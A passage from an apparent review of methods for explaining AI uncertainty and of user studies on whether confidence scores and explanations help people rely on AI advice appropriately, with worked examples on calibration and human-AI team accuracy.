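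3. The software adds the distance $d$ and adjusts the code slightly to lower the total.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 35 times, then shows the user the final input.

Here are some invented figures for a loan applicant:

| Change to the application | Uncertainty | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Slightly higher income | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Higher income and longer job history | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
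| Five attributes changed | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

CLUE would show the third row, which has the lowest total. The developer sets the weight on distance. Doubling that weight would give the second row the lowest total, 0.61, and the user would see a smaller change that left more uncertainty.

The autoencoder can also distort the explanation. If it is too small to reproduce fine detail, its pictures differ from the originals for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty, and CLUE also highlights those differences. Antorán and colleagues observed this in their tests. Several different changes may each make the model certain, so *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of changes close to the original input. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a global version that summarises the explanations for people who audit a model.

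Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on 40 graduate students in machine learning, with ten in each of four groups. Each question showed a person about whom the model was uncertain and another about whom it was certain. The student then had to say whether the model would be certain about a third person. Half of the 18 questions concerned academic performance and half concerned reoffending. The groups differed only in how the researchers had chosen the "certain" example:

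| Source of the "certain" example | Right answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by other people | 62% |
| Chosen at random | 62% |
| A single step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest | 53% |

The gap is large, although the statistical tests treated answers from the same student as independent. The result shows that CLUE helped specialists predict when the model would be unsure, but not that they would use its predictions better, because a model can be right when it is unsure or wrong when it is certain.

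### Counterfactuals for a confidence score

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, answer a question that a sceptical user might ask, such as why a model is 70% confident rather than 40% or less. Their counterfactuals change the confidence but leave the prediction as it was. For a user who asks why the confidence $U(x)$ isn't below some threshold $T$, the method finds the altered input $x'$ that minimises

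$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_{1,w}+\lvert U(x')-T\rvert$$

subject to $U(x')<T$ and an unchanged predicted class. The first term is the size of the change, with each attribute weighted by how little it usually varies. The second keeps the new confidence close to the threshold. The search works directly on the attributes, without an autoencoder.

One of their examples is a married 63-year-old service worker who works 12 hours a week. The model predicts an income below $50,000, and the explanation shows how its confidence would change if the person had a different occupation:

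| Occupation | Displayed confidence | Probability of an income below $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Service (actual) | 57.8% | 79% |
| Skilled specialty | 42.1% | 71% |
| Manager | 30.1% | 65% |

Users didn't see the converted values in the last column. Le and colleagues define confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, so with only two classes, a probability of $p$ for the more likely one gives a confidence of $2p-1$. Anyone who read 30.1% as the chance that the model was right would conclude that it was probably wrong, although the model's estimate of that chance was 65%.

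The experiment had 180 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half worked with income data and half with data on whether employees would leave their jobs. For each dataset, 30 people saw no explanations, 30 saw tables of counterfactuals, and 30 saw graphs of how confidence changed with one attribute. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. On both datasets, the groups with explanations did significantly better than the group without, and they trusted the model more. People's understanding of the model didn't differ significantly between tables and graphs.

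However, the group without explanations saw no confidence scores, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of seeing confidence scores. Many participants could also answer by looking up the relevant value. For categorical attributes such as occupation, about nine in ten of the correct answers that the researchers analysed came from matching the question to the examples shown. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret, because participants didn't have to decide whether a prediction was right. Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions to future work.

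Participants' written reasons show how people can misread these explanations. Job levels appeared as numbers, and many people assumed that confidence rose with the level, although it didn't. For the employee data, this mistake accounted for 39 of the 41 errors that people shown tables made on categorical attributes, and 21 of the 27 that people shown graphs made. Others wouldn't apply an explanation about a sales representative to a laboratory technician. The same pattern held for both jobs in this model, but they couldn't have known that from the explanation.

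### Uncertainty about the explanation

An explanation is itself an estimate, so it can be uncertain too. In the wine example, the uncertainty came from a noisy input, but it can also come from the method that computes the explanation or from the model's training. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, list two methods that add uncertainty to explanations of single predictions, Uncertainty DeepSHAP and Bayesian Local Explanations.

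A simple way to put intervals on feature importances uses one of the shortcuts for computing SHAP. Software can sample $m$ of the possible orders at random and average each attribute's contribution over the sample. If attribute $i$'s contributions have an average of $\hat\phi_i$ and a standard deviation of $s_i$, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat\phi_i\pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}$$

Suppose an attribute contributes 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. With 25 sampled orders, the interval runs from about −2 to 10, so it isn't clear whether the attribute raised or lowered the prediction. With 400 orders, it runs from 2.5 to 5.5. An ordinary bar chart would show the same 4-point bar in both cases.

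More computation narrows this interval but doesn't remove the dependence on training that worried Antorán and colleagues. A developer could measure that dependence by training the model several times on resampled data and explaining the same prediction each time. If being married contributes 20 points in one version, 6 in another and −3 in a third, a user can learn little about the applicant from the first figure.

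Users may not benefit from seeing all this. In the experiment with noisy inputs, shrinking unreliable bars improved decisions, but showing the spread didn't. Developers might therefore do better to use the intervals to decide which bars to shrink or leave out.

### Which measurements make a diagnosis uncertain

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, divide an uncertainty score among a patient's measurements, much as SHAP divides a prediction. Their network compresses the patient's data and makes a diagnosis from the compressed version. A further component, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original data from the same compressed version. The method assumes that the network will rebuild familiar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly. The uncertainty score is

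$$\sigma(x)=\sum_j \omega_j\,\lvert x_j-\hat x_j\rvert$$

where $x_j$ is a measurement, $\hat x_j$ is its rebuilt value, and $\omega_j$ is that measurement's share of the total influence on the diagnosis. A badly rebuilt measurement therefore adds little if the diagnosis hardly depends on it.

In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. Smoking contributed 0.48 of this, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. The data recorded only whether he smoked, and an oncologist who saw the explanation said they would need to know how much. This is the strongest kind of case for explaining uncertainty, because the doctor learns what to ask next. But the idea of asking how much he smoked came from the oncologist, while the method showed only that the network had reconstructed an influential value, smoking, poorly. Nobody tested whether a more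 detailed smoking history would have corrected the prediction.

Wang, Duell and colleagues also ran a user study in which five medical experts each judged nine images of blood cells. The experts first saw the model's classification and its uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed. They then saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the image that contributed to the uncertainty, and said whether it raised, lowered or did not change their confidence in the classification.

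| Model's classification | Uncertainty score | Images | Effect of the explanation on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | 3 | Tended to rise |
| Wrong | High | 3 | Tended to fall |
| Wrong | Low | 3 | Mixed |

When the experts saw only the score, they agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that scores alone don't prevent overreliance, although half of those responses concerned images with a misleadingly low score. In the last row of the table, confidence rose in four responses. The experts said that the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. The researchers treat this as mitigating, but these experts had still become more confident in a wrong answer.

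The study is too small to settle much, and its design favoured the explanations. No image combined a right classification with high uncertainty, so the experts never saw an explanation of uncertainty that might have led them to abandon a right answer. The study also had no group that saw a different kind of highlight, so some of the effect may have come from the mere presence of highlights, as in Lai and Tan's experiment.

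### A map of a model's uncertainty

Newen and colleagues tested a display that combined a global map of uncertainty with local examples. The software, Unsupervised DeepView, plots every image in a dataset as a point and marks the points where the model is uncertain. It also counts an image as uncertain if someone could easily alter it to fool the model. Beside the map, users see some of the images labelled "certain" or "uncertain".

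The 196 participants imagined they ran a company and had to choose software to recognise handwritten digits. They all compared two models by their accuracy figures. The 100 people in the visual group then compared another pair, whose accuracy figures were identical but whose maps differed. One model had far fewer uncertain points, and the pictures it was uncertain about looked badly written. People trusted this model more, giving it an average rating of 2.9 against 3.5 for the other (lower means more trust).

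Newen and colleagues conclude that the display helps people calibrate their trust. But the better model differed from the worse one in two ways, and 36 people said they had judged by the number of uncertain points, while 29 looked at whether the example labels made sense. Judging by the number of points is risky, because an overconfident model would also have few of them. The experiment tested trust in a model as a whole, so it doesn't show whether people could tell which of its outputs to doubt.

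The visual group was no more satisfied with its explanation than the group that saw only accuracy figures (p = 0.25), and trusted it no more (p = 0.93). The researchers report that people mistrusted the visual explanation significantly more, but the p-value was 0.070, above their threshold of 0.05. Some participants found the map's coloured background confusing.

### Signals of recognition inside language models

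Language models often write fluent answers about things they have no information on. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside three small models for signs that a model recognises the name in a question, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

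A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites that list as a combination of a few active features from a large set, and many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. For each feature, the researchers computed a separation score

$$s=f_{\text{unknown}}-f_{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group on which the feature was active. They then picked the features that separated the groups well for all four kinds of name. One such feature was active on the invented film title "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names was active on "12 Angry Men".

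To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed them by adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the model's internal state $x$, giving $x+\alpha d$. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest model refuse almost every question about unknown names and, in one example, a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to answer a question about. The unknown-name feature works partly by reducing how much later parts of the network attend to the name, which they must do to retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

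Such a signal could be more informative than the model's own words. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes". But a model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, active just before the answer, that was stronger on average when the answer was going to be wrong. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, this feature was stronger for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it is useful but would miss many errors.

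*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored knowledge, and that some false answers come from the same process as true ones. For example, a model that has a lot of information about a singer might give the city where she became famous as her birthplace. An uncertainty display based on those signals would then reassure the user about a false answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) distinguishes familiarity with a name from factual reliability.

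*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares several ways of detecting a model's uncertainty. Signals in the wording of an answer worked best on answers that admitted ignorance, which aren't errors, and worst on *confabulations*, which contain no verbal sign of doubt. Of the uncertainty signals, internal ones were best at detecting confabulations. Detection also has to be fast for a live display, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) addresses this for invented names in long answers.

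Ferrando and colleagues tested their signals only on models. Their results don't show whether a warning such as "the model doesn't recognise this name" would help users, or whether users would take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer was right.

### Tracing doubt to conflicting evidence

In fact-checking, a language model may be unsure because its sources disagree. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method that puts such disagreements into words. Their method, CLUE (Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations), shares its name with Antorán and colleagues' method but works quite differently. The model receives a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral.

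The first step is to compute the model's uncertainty from the probabilities $P(y)$ of the three possible verdicts:

$$u=-\sum_y P(y)\ln P(y)$$

Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% give an uncertainty of 0.80, while an even split gives the maximum of 1.10.

The second step is to find the phrases that matter. The software uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model links each word to the others. It looks for strong links between the claim and each piece of evidence, and between the pieces of evidence. It then groups the linked words into pairs of phrases. Another language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

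Finally, the three most important pairs go into a prompt that instructs the first model to give its verdict and explain how these pairs affected its certainty. In one version, the software also reduces the model's attention to all other words while it writes.

This design builds explanations from phrases in the input, so it suits the loan applicant with a high income and missed payments, where the uncertainty comes from the conflict between those two facts. It is less suited to the applicant with the unfamiliar business, where the uncertainty comes from a gap in the training data that no phrase in the input describes.

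Sun and colleagues checked whether the explanations reflected the model's real uncertainty by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the text. A faithful explanation should mention an inserted word more often when that word changed the model's uncertainty a lot. When they just asked models to explain their uncertainty, the correlation was slightly negative for all three models on both datasets. With CLUE, it was between zero and about 0.10, which is better but still very weak. Even the best version mentioned only 44% of the phrase pairs that the prompt told it to use. People still rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful, more informative and more logically consistent than those from simple prompting, which shows that explanations can appeal to people much more than their faithfulness justifies.

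### Testing explanations of uncertainty on fact-checking

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this second CLUE with 208 people, in the largest of these user experiments. The experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the findings on certainty and reliance cited earlier from that work come from the same participants. Each person saw eight claims with the AI's verdict and a certainty percentage. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw CLUE's explanation of the uncertainty, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two pieces of evidence the AI had used.

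One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI labelled this false, with 31% certainty. According to the uncertainty explanation, certainty rose because one source contradicted the claim, but fell because the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" matched it. Those words came from a sentence denying that a professor had ever said this. A careful reader could see from the explanation, but not from the percentage alone, that the low certainty came from a misreading and that the verdict deserved more trust than 31% suggested.

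On average, though, the explanations made no difference to how well people used the AI:

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Percentage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| Used right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Declined wrong verdicts | 68% | 61% | 64% |
| Appropriate decisions | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| People who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

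The "appropriate decisions" row is the average of the two rows above it, since half of the verdicts were right. It is the closest measure to accuracy here, because participants didn't have to judge the claims themselves, and choosing more research over a right verdict takes extra time but isn't a mistake. People with uncertainty explanations declined the most wrong verdicts, as the researchers had hoped, but they also used the fewest right ones. None of these differences was statistically significant. Some participants found it contradictory and confusing when an explanation listed reasons both for and against certainty.

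Warren and colleagues designed their experiment so that verdicts with high certainty were wrong as often as those with low certainty. The certainty percentage therefore carried no information about errors, which made it hard for an explanation of it to help. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Explaining a well-calibrated score might work better.

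People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and relied less on the evidence (−0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups. The groups' averages were almost the same, so negative correlations in all three can't produce a positive one overall. The negative figures may instead be correlations between trust and use of the evidence.

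Participants valued the evidence more than anything else on the screen. They said they had used it in 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation and 31% for the certainty percentage. All but three of the 208 participants opened some of it, whereas in earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues think it helped that the evidence was on the same screen rather than on another website. In early trials, people found the evidence so useful that they read it and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task from judging the claim to judging the AI's verdict.

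All three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it improved their decisions. But the evidence is the most likely reason that people used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones, since the certainty percentage was uninformative and the explanations made no measurable difference. People who had explanations opened fewer of the documents, so the explanations partly replaced the evidence. That did no visible harm here, where the explanations quoted the documents directly, but Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could mislead people by quoting selectively.

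Even people who read the documents had trouble judging them. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

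## Whether better-calibrated trust leads to better decisions

A display can improve people's trust calibration without improving their decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants followed the model more when it was more likely to be right, but the accuracy of their decisions didn't change.

### Where the user is better than the AI

Suppose an AI system is confident on half of its cases and gets 90% of those right. It is unsure on the other half and gets 60% right, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Carla, Dan and Eva each score 65% on their own and differ only in which cases they find hard. Zhang and colleagues' model and participants also averaged 75% and 65%, respectively.

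| | Accuracy where the AI is confident | Accuracy where the AI is unsure | Alone | Following only confident advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 60% | 75% | |
| Carla | 75% | 55% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Dan | 60% | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| Eva | 80% | 50% | 65% | 70% |

All three score higher than they would alone if they follow the AI only when it is confident, but only Dan beats the AI. When the AI is unsure, its answers are right 60% of the time, while Dan's are right 70% of the time and Carla's 55%. Carla would therefore do best to ignore the confidence score and follow the AI every time, which would give her a score of 75%.

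Real users rarely follow such a strict rule. Suppose that, without scores, each person uses the AI's answer on a random half of the cases. With scores, they use it on 80% of the confident cases and 20% of the unsure ones. Their trust is now much better calibrated. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $h$ is the person's, and $d$ is the size of the shift (here 0.3), their accuracy changes by

$$\frac{d}{2}\Bigl[(a_{\text{confident}}-h_{\text{confident}})-(a_{\text{unsure}}-h_{\text{unsure}})\Bigr]$$

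Dan gains 6 points, Carla gains 1.5 and Eva gains nothing. Eva is 10 points worse than the AI whether or not the AI is confident, so following its confident advice more often helps her as much as following its other advice less often hurts her. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people and the model found the same cases hard. If so, their participants were more like Eva or Carla than Dan.

The formula assumes that people can't tell good advice from bad among cases with the same score. Anyone who can will do better than the formula predicts, and an explanation might help them tell the difference.

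### Two ways to lose accuracy

The framework by Guo and colleagues, which the example of Ana and Ben used in a simplified form, can show where each user loses accuracy. It compares four scores:

- The *baseline*, $R_\varnothing$, is the accuracy of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher.
- The *benchmark*, $R$, is the accuracy of a rational decision maker who sees the available information and always sides with the answer more likely to be right.
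- The *mis-reliant benchmark*, $R^m$, is the best accuracy possible for someone who sides with the AI in the same share of disagreements as the user does.
- $B$ is the user's actual accuracy.

The framework then splits the user's loss in two:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Both are fractions of the most anyone could gain by combining the user's answers with the AI's. For Carla that gain is zero, because her benchmark and baseline are both 75%, so the table below gives losses in percentage points instead. Its figures are based on the assumptions that users have only the AI's score and the two answers to go on, and that the user and the AI make errors independently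 within each group.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla follows only confident advice | 72.5% | 75% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Dan follows only confident advice | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Dan always follows the AI | 75% | 80% | 5 | 0 |
| Dan sides with the AI in a random 48% of disagreements | 69.8% | 80% | 0 | 10.2 |

Carla's behaviour matches the AI's confidence perfectly, but she relies on the AI too little. She sides with it in 38% of their disagreements and chooses those where it is most likely to be right, so she has no discrimination loss. In the last row, Dan sides with the AI exactly as often as he should, but he ignores its confidence and loses 10 points. Telling him to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, wouldn't help.

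Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the law-school logic questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Participants followed the AI too often, but this caused only a small loss in performance. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and no kind of explanation significantly reduced either kind of loss. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, even the rational decision maker gained very little from the participants' own answers, so there was almost no room for complementary performance, however well people calibrated their trust.

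These estimates probably exaggerate the discrimination loss. The main analysis assumes that a rational decision maker could know who was right about each question in the data, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark.

They also argue that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational decision maker, because it is computed from the input and the AI's output, which that person has already seen. But they assume this person also knows how often the AI is right in every kind of situation, which real users don't know. They suggest that explanations should supply this knowledge by showing how the AI's answers relate to the truth instead of how the AI reached them.

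### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

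People with AI help did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the second difference would be about 2.3 points. Performance did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations, or with and without confidence displays. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these aids less attention.

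What mattered much more was who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g=0.46$). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI ($g=-0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
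| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI.

The null result for explanations and confidence displays is weaker evidence than it may seem. It comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and it averages over every kind of explanation. The researchers expected some of these factors to interact but had too few studies to detect it. They also didn't record how well people did on the cases where the AI was unsure. Carla and Dan would look identical in their data because both are 10 points worse than the AI on average, even though a confidence score could help Dan, but not Carla, outperform the AI. If the experiments included people of both types, confidence displays could make a large difference for some of them and still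 show little effect on average.

The same team's later and larger synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the data, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Overall, as in the earlier synthesis, people with AI help did better than people alone ($g=0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g=-0.35$). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the papers never tested the AI by itself.

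Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI gave an explanation ($p=0.002$). But the gain was also larger where the AI was better than people, so explanations may have helped just by persuading people to follow the AI. The paper reports no similar link between explanations and doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone, though it does report one for dividing the work, for example by giving people and the AI different parts of a task ($p=0.031$). Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and didn't correct for the number of them.

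### Judging one's own answers

To decide whether to follow the AI, Carla and Dan also need to know how good their own answers are. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that users' reliance depends on how likely they think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A confidence score informs users only about the first.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments on the second, using the income task. Their AI system matched the one in the invented example. It was right on 9 of the 10 profiles where it was confident (average score 90%) and on 6 of the 10 where it was unsure (average score 60%).

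They measured people's self-knowledge with the *expected calibration error*, which sorts a person's $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, suppose someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, and gives ten more with 60% confidence and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and 0 points, so the average error is 10 points.

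In the first experiment, with 94 people, participants' calibration error in judging themselves correlated with both underreliance on the AI (0.40) and overreliance on it (0.34). Showing some participants the AI's confidence reduced their overreliance but increased their underreliance, and their accuracy didn't change significantly.

The second experiment, with 241 participants and no AI, compared three ways to improve the calibration of people's confidence in their own answers. One group had to say why each answer might be wrong, another could bet on each answer, and a third first practised on 20 profiles, with feedback after each one on whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Giving counterarguments and getting feedback both reduced the calibration error, but betting didn't. People who got no help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate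 than the counterargument and feedback groups did.

In the third experiment, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 didn't, and everyone then worked with the AI and saw its confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, people who had received feedback more often went with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. They also showed less underreliance and ended up more accurate.

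However, this doesn't show that better self-knowledge improved their use of the advice. The feedback session also gave them practice with the right answers, and the group was already more accurate before seeing any advice (78%, against 75% for the AI). Their accuracy didn't rise significantly after they saw the advice. Ma and colleagues count any wrong final answer as underreliance if the advice was right, so people who know more will score better on this measure even if they use the advice no better. Overreliance and accuracy when they disagreed with the AI should both have improved if people were using the advice better, but neither changed significantly.

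One reason may be that following the more confident party often fails even when the AI is well calibrated. The AI was unsure but right on six of the 20 profiles, and confident but wrong on one. People with the feedback made more errors than people without it in cases like these, and fewer in the rest.

Good calibration on average is also not enough. Suppose Carla and Dan both know that they are right 65% of the time, but not on which cases. Each states 65% confidence for every answer, which gives a calibration error of zero. Both will follow the AI when its score is 90% and overrule it when its score is 60%. This is the right policy for Dan, but Carla is only 55% accurate on the cases where the AI's score is 60%, so her overall accuracy is 72.5%. To decide correctly, she would have to know that she is less accurate when the AI's score is low.

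A display can make it harder for people to judge how accurate their own decisions are. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's average confidence in their decisions was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI showed high certainty, although that certainty was uninformative. It was only about 0.14 points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Seeing the AI's answer had made them more accurate but hardly changed their confidence (3.66 before and 3.61 after).

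### Adapting support to the user's trust

A user's general trust in a system also affects how they treat each new piece of advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 cases each. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

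Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the display to these ratings. Users saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when it was above 8. Each kind of explanation reduced the error it targeted, and combining them worked well. Showing supporting explanations every time was less useful and made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also helped when trust was high, so extra thinking time may account for some of the benefit.

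Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had 30 people in each group. The figures cover cases where the user's first answer differed from the model's.

| When trust was very low or very high | Same display throughout | Adapted display |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (low trust) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice (high trust) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
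| Sum of both error rates (low or high trust) | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy (low or high trust) | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row matters most. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, their rates of rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice add up to 100%, however often they follow the AI. A lower sum means that they got better at telling right advice from wrong. The confidence scores and explanations in most earlier experiments didn't help people do this.

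There are two reasons for caution. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the table covers only moments of very low or very high trust, and the adapted display itself affected who reached those moments and when. The method also requires users to keep reporting their trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from each session's history, their best estimates correlated only moderately with users' ratings (0.51) and often missed the moments when the display should change.

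### Delegating before seeing the answer

Users sometimes have to decide whether to let an AI act before they know what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied both this decision and the more familiar one of whether to accept an AI's answer. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems whose abilities they didn't know at first.

In one part of the game, the first player to buzz could answer, and a wrong answer cost the whole team its chance. An AI teammate buzzed on its own unless the team muted it. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which together achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment and 73% came too late, when the AI might already have cost the team points. (The paper also says that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average, which is hard to square with these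 shares.)

In the other part, teams agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer, picked with perfect foresight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is clear complementary performance, even though the AI systems were better than the people on average. The 2024 meta-analysis usually found losses in that situation. The likely reason for the difference is that the organisers had commissioned questions on which each side's strengths would make up for the other's weaknesses, which put the players in Dan's position. The result shows that complementary performance is possible under those conditions, but not how common they are outside a quiz.

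The confidence scores did little to improve players' decisions. When players and AI disagreed, the scores were almost useless for finding the right answer, and players cited them for only 2.2% of their decisions. They relied far more on whether the two AI systems agreed (54.8%) and on their own knowledge (35.0%). Agreement with an AI could also mislead them. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

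The teams that were best at quizzes were not the best at using AI. Some of the strongest teams ignored too much good advice, some of the weakest accepted too much bad advice, and those in the middle struck the best balance. This is evidence against Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people who are better at a task also know better when to rely on the AI, but nine teams are too few to refute it.

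### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies controlled which cases people were good at, so none can show whether that determines the value of calibrated trust. An experiment could control this by giving participants information that the AI lacks. Half would get it on cases where the AI is unsure, making them like Dan, and half on cases where the AI is confident, making them like Carla. The information would have to matter more than marital status did to Zhang and colleagues' model, and the two groups should be equally accurate on average when working without the AI. Within each group, researchers would randomly assign people to see a calibrated confidence score, an explanation, both or neither.

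If the arithmetic above is right, the AI's confidence score should make people like Dan more accurate than the AI, while people like Carla should do no better than the AI. If people like Dan follow the score and still don't beat the AI, then calibrating trust to confidence isn't enough even in the most favourable conditions. If an explanation makes people like Carla more accurate than the AI, it must be helping them tell right advice from wrong among cases with the same score. That would be the strongest evidence yet for showing users both the score and an explanation.

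## What happens when the displayed uncertainty is wrong or misread

A confidence score can guide users only if it matches how often the system is right and users read it correctly. Neither is certain when a system is used outside the laboratory.

### How developers check a confidence score

To check a score, developers need cases with known answers that the model did not see in training, because models usually do better on their training data. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained an income model that got 90% of its training cases right but only 80% of new ones.

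Developers can then calculate the expected calibration error, as Ma and colleagues did for people's own answers, by comparing confidence with accuracy within groups of outputs. Suppose a bank tests a model on 200 past loans:

| Average confidence | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
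| 55% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 10 points. A cruder check, comparing the model's average confidence over all 200 loans (81%) with its overall accuracy (73%), gives a gap of only 8 points, because the model's underconfidence in the bottom group partly cancels its overconfidence in the others.

The error also depends on how the outputs are grouped. Merging the two lower groups would reduce it from 10 points to 8. Small groups also produce gaps by chance. With 40 outputs, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would typically differ from its stated confidence by about 8 points, so the 5-point gap in the bottom group could easily be due to chance.

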